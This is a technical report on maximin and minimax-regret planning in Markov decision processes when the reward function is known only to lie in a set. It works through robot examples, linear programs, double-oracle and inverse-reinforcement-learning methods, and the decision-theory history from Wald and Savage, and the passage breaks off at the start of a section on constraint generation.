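# Maximin and Minimax-Regret Planning over Sets of Reward Functions

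## What it means to plan with a set of reward functions

An agent plans with a set of reward functions when the people who built it cannot say exactly what should count as success and know only that the right reward function is in a set of candidates. For instance, the owner of a warehouse robot may be sure that a broken crate is worse than a late one, but be unable to say how many late crates would be as bad as one broken crate.

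An agent with a set of candidate reward functions can choose a plan by several rules. The *maximin* rule selects the plan whose worst result across the candidates is best. *Minimax regret* compares each plan with the best achievable result under each reward function and selects the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. If the candidates can be assigned probabilities, the agent can instead maximize the average result, or adjust that average for the bad cases. These rules often select different plans, even in very small problems.

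### Markov decision processes and occupancy measures

The usual model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which has a set of states and a set of actions. Transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a distribution p₀ gives the chance of starting in each state. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It is deterministic if it always takes the same action in a given state, and randomized if it may choose at random.

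Rewards arrive over time, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later ones count for less: a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value. The *return* of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards. In this form it looks like something one must work out afresh whenever the reward function changes. A different way of writing it avoids that. Let f(s, a) be the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards:

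f(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(state s and action a at step t)

This list of numbers is the policy's *occupancy measure*. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls its entries state-action frequencies and shows, by changing the order in which one adds things up, that

return = Σ r(s, a) · f(s, a) = r·f,

where the sum runs over all pairs of state and action. Instead of adding rewards step by step, one counts the visits to each pair and multiplies each count by its reward.

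Suppose a robot starts at a dock. At each step it can wait there, for a reward of 0, or drive to a field, for a reward of −1. Once in the field, it works forever and receives a reward of 3 at each step. Let the discount factor be γ = 1/2. If the robot drives at step 0, the occupancy is 1 for driving and 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 for working, so the return is (−1)·1 + 3·1 = 2. If it instead tosses a fair coin at each step at the dock and drives on heads, the occupancy is 2/3 each for waiting, driving and working, so the return is 4/3. Now suppose the reward for working is 0. The occupancies don't change, so the returns become −1 for driving at once and −2/3 for the coin policy, and the best policy is now to wait forever, with a return of 0.

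The return is the inner product of the occupancy measure, which captures the policy and the environment, and the reward function, which captures the goal. It is therefore linear in each. Uncertainty about the transition probabilities is harder to handle because the return is not, in general, linear in them.

Not every list of numbers is an occupancy measure. The visits to a state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere, so for every state s′

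Σₐ f(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · f(s, a),

where the sum on the right runs over all pairs (s, a). Conversely, any non-negative f that meets these conditions belongs to some policy, and one can read that policy off by dividing: the probability of action a in state s is f(s, a) over the total for s. (For the coin-tossing robot at the dock this is 2/3 over 4/3, or one half.) Since the conditions are linear, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces in many dimensions, and its corners belong to deterministic policies. Call this polytope F. Policies that take the whole history of states and actions into account add no new points to it. With a single known reward function some corner always gives the best return, so a deterministic policy is enough. With several candidates that need no longer hold.

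### Where a reward set comes from

The *reward set* R contains every reward function that remains possible given what is known. Regan and Boutilier (2012) argue in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* that people can rarely narrow it to a single function by introspection, because it is hard to turn preferences into exact numbers, an MDP requires such a number for every state and action, and it is easy to confuse how good a state is in itself with how good the states it leads to are. People can often give bounds, such as "between −5 and 0". Each answer to a question like "is this reward at least b?" tightens the bounds and removes part of the set.

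Demonstrations also narrow the set by excluding reward functions under which the demonstrated behaviour would make no sense. However, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) shows that several reward functions can fit the same expert behaviour, or the same comparisons between trajectories, however much data one collects. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, adding a bonus for entering a state and subtracting it, suitably discounted, on leaving doesn't change the optimal policies in any MDP. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the remaining reward functions favour different behaviour.

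A reward set can also arise from a reward function that a designer wrote. The designer had certain situations in mind and may have left out something that matters in others. The written function then serves as a *proxy reward*, and the set consists of the functions the designer may plausibly have meant. Inverse reward design is an inference method for this case.

### Three rules applied to one robot

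Consider a robot that has to fetch something from the far side of a patch of ground, where the ground is a type its designers never considered. It can stay where it is, take a detour that crosses part of the patch, or take a shortcut straight over it. Two reward functions remain possible. Under r1 the ground is harmless, and under r2 driving on it does damage.

| Policy | Return under r1 | Return under r2 | Lowest return | Largest regret | Expected return if r1 has probability 0.9 |
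|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Detour | 8 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 7.1 |
| Shortcut | 10 | −10 | −10 | 10 | 8 |

A *maximin policy* solves

maximize over f in F: the minimum over r in R of r·f.

The maximin rule chooses the policy whose worst return across the candidate reward functions is highest. The worst returns here are 0, −1 and −10, so the robot stays. Randomizing does not help, because any chance of setting off lowers the return under r2 below zero. The rule guarantees a return of at least 0 whichever candidate is right, but in this case the return is also never higher than 0, and the robot never fetches anything.

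Regret needs one more quantity. Let V\*(r) be the best return that any policy can reach under r. The *regret* of a policy under r is V\*(r) − r·f, the amount it leaves unclaimed if r is correct, and a *minimax-regret policy* solves

minimize over f in F: the maximum over r in R of V\*(r) − r·f.

In the example, V\* is 10 under r1, where the shortcut is best, and 0 under r2, where staying is best. Staying has regrets of 10 and 0 under r1 and r2, the detour 2 and 1, and the shortcut 0 and 10. The largest regrets are therefore 10, 2 and 10, so the robot takes the detour. The guarantee is now relative to the best policy. Whichever reward function is right, no other policy would have done more than 2 better. A randomized policy can lower the largest regret slightly. Taking the detour with probability 10/11 and the shortcut with probability 1/11 has a regret of 20/11, about 1.82, under both reward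 functions.

Both rules can be read as a game in which the planner chooses a policy and an imagined opponent then chooses the reward function that is worst for the planner. Under maximin the opponent tries to make the policy's return low, while under minimax regret it tries to widen the gap to the best policy, so a reward function under which every policy does badly is no use to it. Regan and Boutilier count this in favour of regret, since a policy is penalized under a reward function r only if some other policy would have done better under r. Adding a constant to every return under one candidate reward function therefore leaves all regrets unchanged, but it can change the maximin policy.

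Minimax regret also has a drawback: it treats a missed gain of 10 as equal to an actual loss of 10, so staying and taking the shortcut are equally bad in the table. The objection that wrecking the ground is surely worse than failing to deliver a parcel is about the numbers at least as much as the rule, since r2 should assign the damage a lower reward if it is worse than −10. But both minimax regret and maximin depend on somebody having set these magnitudes roughly right across the candidate reward functions.

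The remaining rule needs a *posterior*, a probability distribution over the reward functions after the evidence is in. With p(r) for the posterior probability of r, the agent solves

maximize over f in F: Σ p(r) · (r·f).

If r1 has probability 0.9, the expected returns are 0 for staying, 0.9·8 − 0.1·1 = 7.1 for the detour and 0.9·10 − 0.1·10 = 8 for the shortcut. The shortcut has the highest expected return, so the robot drives straight over the ground.

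### Why averaging produces no caution

The last result does not come from an unlucky choice of numbers. Because the return is linear in the reward function, the average can move inside the product:

Σ p(r) · (r·f) = (Σ p(r) · r)·f = r̄·f,

where r̄ is the mean reward function, which gives each state and action its average reward under the posterior. Maximizing expected return over a whole distribution of reward functions is therefore the same problem as maximizing return under r̄ alone. The spread of the distribution has dropped out. Two posteriors with the same mean lead to the same policies, even if one of them is certainty and the other a wild guess.

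Switching from r1 to r2 lowers the robot's return by 20 on the shortcut and by 9 on the detour. A one-in-ten chance of r2 therefore has the same effect on the plan as certain losses of 2 and 0.9. The robot would act the same whether its designers knew that the ground does this mild amount of damage or thought there was a one-in-ten chance that it does ten times as much and otherwise does none. The probability of harm still affects the plan. The robot takes the shortcut if r1 has probability above 9/11 (about 0.82), takes the detour if it is between 1/9 and 9/11, and stays where it is if it is below 1/9. But the probability matters only through the mean reward, so uncertainty does not by itself make the robot more cautious.

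A convinced Bayesian will see no defect here. If the rewards measure what matters and the probabilities are right, taking the shortcut yields more value on average than refusing it. I think the reply has to address the probabilities.

A designer who sets a probability at 0.9 when it should be 0.8 has sent the robot over ground it should have avoided, and for ground that nobody considered in advance, it is hard to see what would justify either figure. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) argue similarly about software that decides on behalf of users in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*. Sensible prior probabilities over the preferences of a wide class of people, they argue, are difficult to construct and to compute with, while bounds are much easier to obtain. They accept that averaging may be entirely appropriate where good probabilities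 exist.

The policy with the highest expected return also has the lowest expected regret, because the expected value of V\*(r) does not depend on the chosen policy. In the example, the expected regrets are 9, 1.9 and 1, and the shortcut again has the lowest. Minimax regret uses a policy's largest regret over the set instead of its average. Since an average cannot exceed its largest term, a policy's largest regret is an upper bound on its expected regret under every posterior on the set, and for the detour this bound is 2.

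The reduction to the mean reward assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the reward function while it acts. In an example from Grand-Clément, there is one state and two actions. Under one candidate, the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0; under the other candidate, the rewards are reversed. If the candidates are equally probable, each action has a mean reward of 1/2, and with γ = 0.9 every policy has an expected return of 5. An agent that observes its first reward knows which action to take from then on, so it can achieve an expected return of 9.5. Uncertainty then affects the plan, because information has value. A robot whose true reward exists only in its designer's intentions cannot observe such rewards, unless it can ask about them.

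### Origins in Wald and Savage

The worst-case rules come from statistics. Abraham Wald wanted a general theory of how to act on incomplete data without assuming probabilities for the unknown state of the world. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, traces the idea to a 1939 paper in which Wald proposed minimizing the greatest expected loss. By 1945 Wald was treating the statistician's problem as a game against Nature. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, used results about two-person zero-sum games to prove that minimax solutions exist under weak conditions. If loss is the negative of return, minimizing the greatest loss is the same as maximizing the lowest return, hence the name maximin.

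In *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), a review of Wald's work, Leonard Savage redefined "loss" as the shortfall from the best result attainable in each state of the world, which is what this report calls regret. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage avoids the word "regret" as too emotional and reports that Wald always stated the rule in terms of negative income and regarded the regret version as Savage's. Savage was less sure, because in the problems Wald thought typical, the best attainable income was zero in every state, which makes the two versions the same.

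Savage argues against the negative-income version with the example of a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1 whatever its condition. Using it brings 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective, so a maximin chooser throws it away. Now suppose a free test of the ladder is available. If the ladder is defective, no way of using the test can yield more than −1, and the only way to be sure of getting −1 is to throw the ladder away whatever the test shows. The maximin chooser therefore ignores the test, however good it is. Under minimax regret, the test is useful. Throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2 and using a defective one has a regret of 9, but following a test that is wrong one time in twenty reduces the largest expected regret to 0.45. However, *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism* (Parmigiani, 1992) gives an example in which the same objection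 applies to minimax regret but not to maximin.

Regan and Boutilier remark that Savage suggested minimax regret without endorsing it. This is accurate, but it leaves out how Savage's view changed. In 1954, Savage thought the rule could not be defended categorically, and gave the example of an even-money bet that internal combustion engines would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Under minimax regret, one would toss a coin to decide whether to take the bet, though anyone with ordinary judgement would have bet against obsolescence. Savage was still willing to use the rule where the largest regret was small relative to the stakes, and where a group had to act together despite differing opinions. But the 1971 preface to the second edition lists minimax rules among "ill-founded" devices.

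Savage's doubts concerned uncertainty about the world. Boutilier and colleagues replaced the unknown state with an unknown utility function, so the regret is that of a system that does not know what its user wants. Regan and Boutilier made the same substitution in MDPs. The objection from the motor-car bet still applies, because a rule that depends only on the set of candidates makes no use of good reasons to think one far more probable than another.

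## Computing a maximin policy

Computing a maximin policy means finding the occupancy measure f in F whose lowest return over the reward set R is as high as possible. For a given policy, finding the worst reward function is easy because the return r·f is linear in r, so the task is to minimize a linear function over R. The difficulty of maximizing this lowest return over F depends mostly on the shape of R. This formulation assumes an opponent who picks one reward function for the whole run. An opponent who could pick a new one at every step would be stronger and would force more caution.

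### Linear programs for lists and polytopes

Suppose R is a list of K reward functions. A policy guarantees a return of z if its return is at least z under every one of them, so a maximin policy solves

maximize z over f and z, subject to

rᵢ·f ≥ z for i = 1, …, K,

f in F.

The objective and all the constraints, including the flow conditions that define F, are linear, so this is a linear program that standard software can solve. It has one variable for each state-action pair, plus z, and each additional candidate adds one constraint. One then computes the policy from f.

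More often R comes as a set of inequalities, such as "a broken crate is at least five times as bad as a late one". Written together as Cr ≤ d, they describe a polytope. One could list its corners and use the program above, but n rewards with an upper and a lower bound each already give 2ⁿ corners. Linear programming duality avoids the list. For a fixed f,

the minimum of r·f subject to Cr ≤ d

equals

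the maximum of −d·y subject to Cᵀy = −f and y ≥ 0.

The planner already maximizes over f, so the two maximizations merge into one linear program that maximizes −d·y jointly over f in F and y. Each entry of y corresponds to one inequality and shows roughly how much the guaranteed return would fall if that inequality were one unit looser.

Grand-Clément adds two tractable cases. If R is a set defined by finitely many convex constraints, such as a ball around an estimate, duality usually gives a convex program instead of a linear one. For any other closed, bounded and convex set, iterative methods work as long as one can minimize a linear function over it.

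The set of reward functions must be bounded. If 10r is a candidate whenever r is, a policy with a negative return under any candidate has no lowest return. Demonstrations naturally produce such sets, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a small example of a reward function that makes all policies equally good in the expert's environment. The function therefore fits the demonstration at any scale, but scaling it up makes the planner's shortfall in a second environment arbitrarily large. Confining the rewards to a hypercube prevents this.

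### The shortcut for independent bounds

One kind of polytope needs no special method. Suppose each reward r(s, a) lies between a lower bound l(s, a) and an upper bound u(s, a), and knowing one reward tells nothing about the others. Visit frequencies are never negative, so the opponent can do no better than to set every reward to its lower bound, whatever the policy:

the minimum over r in R of r·f = l·f.

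The maximin problem is then ordinary planning with the reward function l. Any MDP solver will do, and some deterministic policy is optimal.

For the robot at the dock, waiting gives 0, driving to the field gives −1, and γ = 1/2. If the reward for working in the field is between b and 3, driving at once guarantees −1 + b. The robot therefore drives if b is above 1 and otherwise waits forever. Raising the upper bound from 3 to 3,000 doesn't change this policy.

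Regan and Boutilier drew independent reward bounds for every state-action pair in their random test problems. The maximin policies in those tests were therefore the best policies for rewards at their lower bounds, although Regan and Boutilier used a more general algorithm to compute them. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues note the same effect for rewards built from non-negative features in *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward* (2021). If each feature's weight can be anything from −1 to 1, the worst case is a weight of −1 on every feature.

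The shortcut fails when the rewards constrain one another. Suppose there is one state with two actions, each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the two rewards add up to 1. A policy that chooses each action with probability 1/2 guarantees an expected reward of 1/2, because the opponent cannot lower one reward without raising the other by the same amount. The shortcut sets both rewards to 0, which the constraint rules out, and so wrongly implies that no policy can guarantee more than 0.

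### The least favourable mixture

Grand-Clément uses this one-state problem, with only the two extreme reward functions as candidates, to show that a maximin policy may have to randomize. If the planner takes the first action with probability x, its lowest return is min(x, 1 − x)/(1 − γ). Always taking the same action therefore guarantees only 0, while taking each action with probability 1/2 guarantees 1/(2(1 − γ)), which is 5 for γ = 0.9.

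The minimax theorem describes the opponent's side. Let q be a list of probabilities, one for each candidate. Then

the maximum over f of minᵢ rᵢ·f = the minimum over q of V\*(Σ qᵢrᵢ).

On the left the planner commits to a policy and the opponent replies, while on the right the opponent commits to a mixture of reward functions and the planner replies with the best policy for their mean. The *least favourable mixture* is the one that minimises the planner's best return. It solves the dual of the linear program for a list of reward functions, so solvers usually report it along with the policy.

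A maximin policy is always optimal for the least favourable mixture. Let z\* be the common value of the two sides. The maximin policy has a return of at least z\* under every candidate, and so under every mixture. No policy has a return above z\* under the least favourable mixture, so the maximin policy has a return of exactly z\* under that mixture. Its return is therefore also exactly z\* under each candidate to which the mixture gives any weight.

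A maximin planner therefore acts as if it were averaging over a posterior, but this implied "belief" depends on what the planner stands to gain. For the robot facing the strange patch of ground, the least favourable mixtures give the harmless reward function r1 a probability of at most 1/9, so the robot stays put as if it were at least 8/9 sure of doing damage. If the detour were worth 98 under r1 instead of 8, the robot would still stay put, but as if it were at least 98/99 sure, even though the evidence about the ground is the same.

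The converse does not hold, because a policy can be optimal for the least favourable mixture and still guarantee very little. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with one state and three actions. The first action gives 3 under one reward function and 0 under the other, the second does the reverse, and the third averages 1 across the two. Under equal weights the first two actions average 3/2, so a planner that takes a best action may always take the first, which guarantees 0. Choosing between those two with equal probability guarantees 3/(2(1 − γ)). Finding the mixture and then planning for it therefore gives the right value but not necessarily a maximin policy. The policy has to come from the program for f, or from a regularized version of the problem such as the one the paper proposes.

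People may not want a randomized policy. Grand-Clément mentions treatment decisions in health care, where a random choice is hard to explain. But ruling out randomization makes the computation much harder. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) limits how much the opponent can lower the rewards in total and proves that finding the best deterministic policy is strongly NP-hard even with two stages, so no efficient general algorithm exists unless P = NP. The best randomized policy is also not a good guide to the best deterministic one. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs (Technical Report)* (2019) deals with the related problem of finding deterministic policies for several objectives at once, which is also NP-hard, but it solves cases with tens of thousands of states by mixed-integer programming.

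### What carries over from ordinary planning

With a single known reward function, there is always a policy that depends only on the current state, never randomizes, and is best from every starting state. Grand-Clément shows which of these properties still hold when the transitions are known but the rewards are not.

If R is closed and bounded, there is still a stationary policy, one that depends only on the current state, that is maximin among all policies, including those that remember every earlier state and action. R need not be convex, and its constraints may link the rewards of different states in any way.

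The best policy can depend on where the agent starts, however. Grand-Clément's example has two states, γ = 0, and a number t between 0 and 1 that the opponent controls. In the first state, the sensible action gives 1 − t. In the second, a safe action gives 0 and a risky one gives 2t − 1. An agent that starts in the second state should take the safe action, since t may be 0. If it is equally likely to start in either state, it should take the risky action half the time in the second state, because the risky action's reward rises with t and offsets the falling reward in the first state. This mixed policy guarantees an expected return of 1/4, while always taking the safe action guarantees only 0. An agent that replans after seeing its starting state will choose the safe action in the second state and lose the guarantee of 1/4.

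Whether observing rewards improves the guarantee depends on whether R is convex. In the one-state problem, an agent that cannot observe its rewards is guaranteed 5 whether R contains only the two extreme reward functions or all their mixtures too. With only the two extremes, observation raises the guarantee from 5 to 9.5, just as it raised the expected return when the two were equally probable. If R includes the mixtures, observation adds nothing, because the opponent can choose the reward function that gives 1/2 for both actions and leaves nothing to learn.

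All of this assumes that the transitions are known. Grand-Clément proves that even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard in general when rewards and transitions are both uncertain and rewards may depend on the next state.

### The double-oracle method

A linear program over all state-action pairs becomes slow in large environments, and it doesn't use the fast algorithms for planning with one known reward function. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) shows how to use those algorithms. In the paper's example, a robot must reach a goal in a mapped room while being seen as little as possible by sensors that an opponent has hidden there. Each possible placement of the sensors gives a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed.

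The method keeps a short list of policies and a short list of reward functions, starting with one of each, and repeats these steps:

1. Solve the small game between the two lists. This gives a mixture of the listed policies and a mixture of the listed reward functions.
2. Plan for the mean of the mixed reward functions with an ordinary planner, and add the resulting policy to the list. Its return is a ceiling, since no policy can guarantee more.
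3. Find the reward function in R that is worst for the mixed policy, and add it to the list. The return under it is a floor, since the mixed policy guarantees that much.
4. Stop when the highest floor and the lowest ceiling found so far meet, or are close enough.

In the example with the patch of ground, suppose the lists start with the shortcut and r1. The shortcut is the best reply to r1, so the ceiling is 10. The worst reward function for the shortcut is r2, so the floor is −10, and r2 joins the list. The opponent now puts all its weight on r2. The best reply is to stay, which lowers the ceiling to 0. Once staying is on the list, it is the best policy in the small game, and the floor also rises to 0. The floor and ceiling are now equal, so the method stops without having added the detour to the list.

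The double-oracle method is fast because it skips most of the policies and reward functions. On a grid of 54 × 45 cells with 32 sensor placements, McMahan and colleagues solved the linear program directly in 56.8 seconds and with the double-oracle method in 1.9 seconds. On a grid of 135 × 113 cells with 92 placements, the times were 8,713 and 18.3 seconds, though a shortage of memory slowed the direct solver on the larger problems. The double-oracle method took between 14 and 47 rounds in every test. In the solution they illustrate, the opponent puts nearly all its probability on four of the 32 placements.

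The method always finishes if there are finitely many candidates, but it can be slow. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, built a game in which two players each spell out a k-bit number one bit at a time. The larger number wins, with a bonus for winning by exactly one. The best reply is always one higher than the opponent's highest number so far, so the method climbs through the numbers one at a time. It takes a number of rounds proportional to 2ᵏ, although the number of states is only proportional to k. Both players in these games make a long series of moves. A planner with a modest list of reward functions can always solve the linear program instead, since its size does not grow with the number of policies.

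### Preparing a set of policies

Zahavy and colleagues apply a similar procedure to an agent that learns its reward function before acting but can only choose among policies prepared in advance. They write the reward as a weighted sum of d known features, w·φ, where the weight vector w has length at most 1. Starting with a single policy, they repeatedly find the weights for which the best policy in the set earns the lowest return, compute an optimal policy for those weights, and add it to the set. Each addition strictly raises the worst-case return, and the procedure stops when no single policy would raise it further.

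Because the set of weights is convex, the minimax theorem applies again, and an agent that sees w before picking the best policy from the set has the same worst case as one that chooses the best random mixture of those policies without seeing w. Zahavy and colleagues also prove a limit on how good the worst case can be. If exactly one feature is active at each step, the opponent can give every feature the weight −1/√d. With returns scaled by 1 − γ, every policy then gets −1/√d, so adding policies to the set cannot raise the worst case above that value.

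Having several policies helps when the reward function is not the worst one. Zahavy and colleagues tested their sets of policies on 500 random reward functions in a gridworld. Four policies from their procedure reached an average return of 0.1, while two simpler ways of choosing policies needed seven and nine policies to reach the same return.

### Reward sets from demonstrations

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, used the same kind of game to learn from an expert whose reward function is unknown. They too write rewards as weighted sums of features, but they assume that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, which means that the designer knows for each feature that more of it is better. If μ is the vector of a policy's discounted feature totals and μ_E is the expert's, the planner solves

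maximize over policies: the minimum over w of w·μ − w·μ_E.

The expert's return is the *reference point*, which counts as zero under each reward function. With this choice, the value of the game is never negative. By the minimax theorem, the value is the same if the opponent chooses w first, and for a known w the best policy is at least as good as the expert's. The value is positive when some policy beats the expert on every feature.

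The algorithm starts with equal weights on all features. In each round it plans a policy for the current weights, then shifts weight away from the features on which that policy does well compared with the expert and toward the others. At the end it picks one policy at random from all the rounds. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

Syed and Schapire tested their algorithm in a simulated car on a three-lane road, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They compared it with an earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng, which matches the expert's feature totals. One expert drove fast and hit other cars 1.1 times a second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm copied both the speed and the collisions, while Syed and Schapire's drove just as fast but had 0.5 collisions a second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to crash. Abbeel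 and Ng's algorithm copied this expert too, with 2.23 collisions a second, while Syed and Schapire's had none.

These gains come from knowing the sign of each feature's reward weight. If a designer is unsure of a sign and includes both the feature and its negative, the value of the game drops to zero and the algorithm goes back to imitating the expert. The method also works without an expert if μ_E is set to zero, which gives plain maximin. In the driving test, the maximin policy drove at medium speed and hit nothing.

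Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, use the expert differently. The demonstration determines which reward functions are possible, and the planner then maximizes the lowest return itself, not the lowest gain over the expert. A weight vector w is *consistent* if the expert comes within ε of the best return under it:

w·μ_E ≥ w·μ − ε for every policy.

An example with two roads shows how maximin differs from Syed and Schapire's rule. The expert takes the top road, which is worth 100 under one reward function and 70 under another. The bottom road is worth 90 under both. With ε = 25, both reward functions are consistent with the expert's choice, since the expert falls at most 20 short of the best road. Syed and Schapire's rule chooses the top road because the bottom road could be worth 10 less than the expert's. Maximin chooses the bottom road because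 its worst-case value is 90, compared with 70 for the top road.

In the expert's own environment, though, the best policy under each consistent reward function is at most ε better than the expert's, so no policy can improve on the expert's guaranteed return by more than ε. If ε = 0, the expert's policy is already maximin. The reward function that is zero everywhere is also consistent, because every policy is optimal under it. Unless something else rules it out, such as a known reward for reaching a goal, no policy can guarantee a return above zero.

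The consistent set has one inequality for every policy, far too many to write down. But checking a given w takes only one run of an MDP solver. The solver finds the best policy for w, and if that policy beats the expert by more than ε, w violates its inequality. The ellipsoid method needs only this check. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains the solution, tests the centre, and uses the violated inequality to cut away part of the ellipsoid, repeating until what remains is small enough. Huang and colleagues prove that this yields an exact maximin policy in polynomial time, but the algorithm is slow because it runs one ellipsoid computation inside another.

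They therefore ran a simpler method. In each round, the planner finds the best policy for the sum of the opponent's past weights plus random noise, and the opponent finds the consistent weights that are worst for the sum of the planner's past feature totals, also with noise. The final policy is the planner's policy from a randomly chosen round. The gap between its guarantee and the maximin value shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. The proven bound is loose. With five features, 5,000 rounds and 90% confidence, it still allows a shortfall of about 4.6 when the weights lie between −1 and 1. The stronger reason to use the method is how it performed in tests.

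In the main test, an expert crossed a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain, and the planner then had to cross a 50 × 50 grid with a fifth type added. In 100 runs, the maximin policy never entered the fifth terrain and otherwise favoured the same types as the expert. A comparison policy that assigned the new terrain a random reward between −1 and 0 often crossed it. The maximin policy's avoidance follows almost directly from the set-up. The demonstration does not constrain the fifth terrain's weight, so the shortcut for independent bounds applies and the planner assumes the terrain has the lowest possible reward.

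In another test, a cart had to balance a pole between two marked zones whose effects were unknown. The first expert demonstrated the task with only the left zone present and avoided it. Given this demonstration, the maximin policy kept away from both zones. Huang and colleagues then added a demonstration from a second expert, who moved into the right zone when only that zone was present. The new policy ranged further to the right.

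## Computing a minimax-regret policy

A minimax-regret policy is a maximin policy for shifted returns. Reversing the sign of regret turns the problem into

maximize over f in F: the minimum over r in R of r·f − V\*(r).

The planner again maximizes a worst case, but it first subtracts the best achievable return under each reward function from the policy's return under that function. Syed and Schapire's rule has the same form but subtracts the expert's return instead.

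One can also apply the shift to the rewards. Every policy's discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so subtracting (1 − γ)V\*(r) from every reward in r lowers every policy's return by V\*(r). If R is a list, one can shift each reward function this way and use any of the maximin methods. If R is a polytope, the problem is much harder, because V\*(r) is not linear in r and the shifted reward functions generally don't form a polytope.

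### The linear program for a list

For a list of K reward functions, an ordinary planner first computes V\*(rᵢ) for each one. A minimax-regret policy then solves

minimize δ over f and δ, subject to

V\*(rᵢ) − rᵢ·f ≤ δ for i = 1, …, K,

f in F.

This linear program is the same size as the one for maximin.

Suppose the robot facing the strange patch of ground takes the detour with probability p and the shortcut with probability 1 − p. Its regret is 2p under r1, where the ground is harmless, and p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 9p under r2, where driving does damage. The two are equal at p = 10/11, which gives the regret of 20/11 found earlier.

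We can confirm from the opponent's side that no other policy does better, including those that sometimes stay. Suppose the opponent chooses r1 with probability 9/11. The expected regret is then 90/11 for staying and 20/11 for both the detour and the shortcut. Every policy therefore has an expected regret of at least 20/11 under this mixture, so its largest regret is also at least 20/11.

In general, the minimax theorem gives

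minimax regret = the maximum over q of Σ qᵢV\*(rᵢ) − V\*(Σ qᵢrᵢ).

The first term is the expected return of a planner who learns the reward function before choosing a policy, and the second is that of a planner who must choose without knowing it. The least favourable mixture for regret therefore maximises the value of knowing the reward function. For maximin, the least favourable mixtures gave r1 a probability of at most 1/9, as if the robot were nearly sure of doing damage. A planner who is nearly sure of the reward function gains little by learning it, so the mixture for regret is less extreme.

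### Why a polytope is harder

Take the robot at the dock again, with γ = 1/2, a reward of 0 for waiting and −1 for driving to the field, and let the reward w for working there be anything from 0 to 3. The maximin policy waits forever. If x is the discounted number of times the robot drives, which lies between 0 and 1, its return is x(w − 1). The best achievable return is w − 1 if w is above 1 and 0 otherwise. The regret is therefore 2(1 − x) at w = 3 and x at w = 0. These are equal at x = 2/3, which is the policy of tossing a fair coin at each step and driving on heads. Its largest regret is 2/3. (Raising the upper bound to 3,000 would make the robot drive almost at once, though it leaves the maximin policy unchanged.)

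Regret is a convex function of the reward, so checking the two ends of the interval was enough. V\*(r) is the maximum of many linear functions, one for each policy, and subtracting the linear term r·f keeps it convex. A convex function over a polytope is largest at some corner. But there may be exponentially many corners, and a search that moves from corner to corner can stop at one that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. A maximin opponent doesn't have this problem because it minimizes a linear function.

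The difficulty also remains when the rewards have independent bounds. The regret opponent in effect chooses both a rival policy g and a reward function r to make r·g − r·f large. It still has to find the best g, although the reward function is easy to find once g is given. Each reward takes its upper bound where g visits more often than f, and its lower bound where f visits more often.

Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, according to *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010). A small example shows how this hardness can arise. An agent starts in one of n equally likely states and chooses once between left and right. In state s, left gives a reward of xₛ and right gives −xₛ. The designers know that each xₛ lies between −1 and 1 and that Σ aₛxₛ = 0 for given positive integers aₛ.

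Tossing a fair coin in every state has an expected return of 0, while the best policy gets the average of |xₛ|. No policy has a lower maximum regret than the coin, because if x is possible then so is −x, and whatever a policy gains under one it loses under the other. The minimax regret is therefore the largest possible average of |xₛ|. It equals 1 exactly when some possible x has every xₛ equal to 1 or −1, which means that the numbers aₛ split into two groups with equal sums. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 split this way, but 1, 1 and 3 don't, and their minimax regret is 8/9. Deciding whether a list of numbers splits evenly is NP-complete, so minimax regret can't be computed efficiently in general unless P = NP, even when the agent moves only once and may randomize.

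### Why planning step by step fails

Ordinary planners use dynamic programming, which finds the best action for each state from the values of the states that may follow, so they don't have to search through whole policies. Regan and Boutilier point out that using dynamic programming for regret gives the opponent too much power, because it could then choose new rewards at every stage.

Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. Under one reward function, red gives 1 and blue gives 0 in both rooms. Under the other, the rewards are reversed. Without discounting, pressing red and then blue has a regret of 1 under either reward function, while pressing the same button twice has a regret of 2 under one of them. If an opponent could choose the reward function separately in each room, it could make every press the wrong one. All four deterministic plans would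 then have a regret of 2, so planning against this opponent would not show that pressing different buttons is better.

### Constraint generation

Regan and Boutilier's solution, first published in 2009, keeps a short list of reward functions and lengthens it only where necessary:

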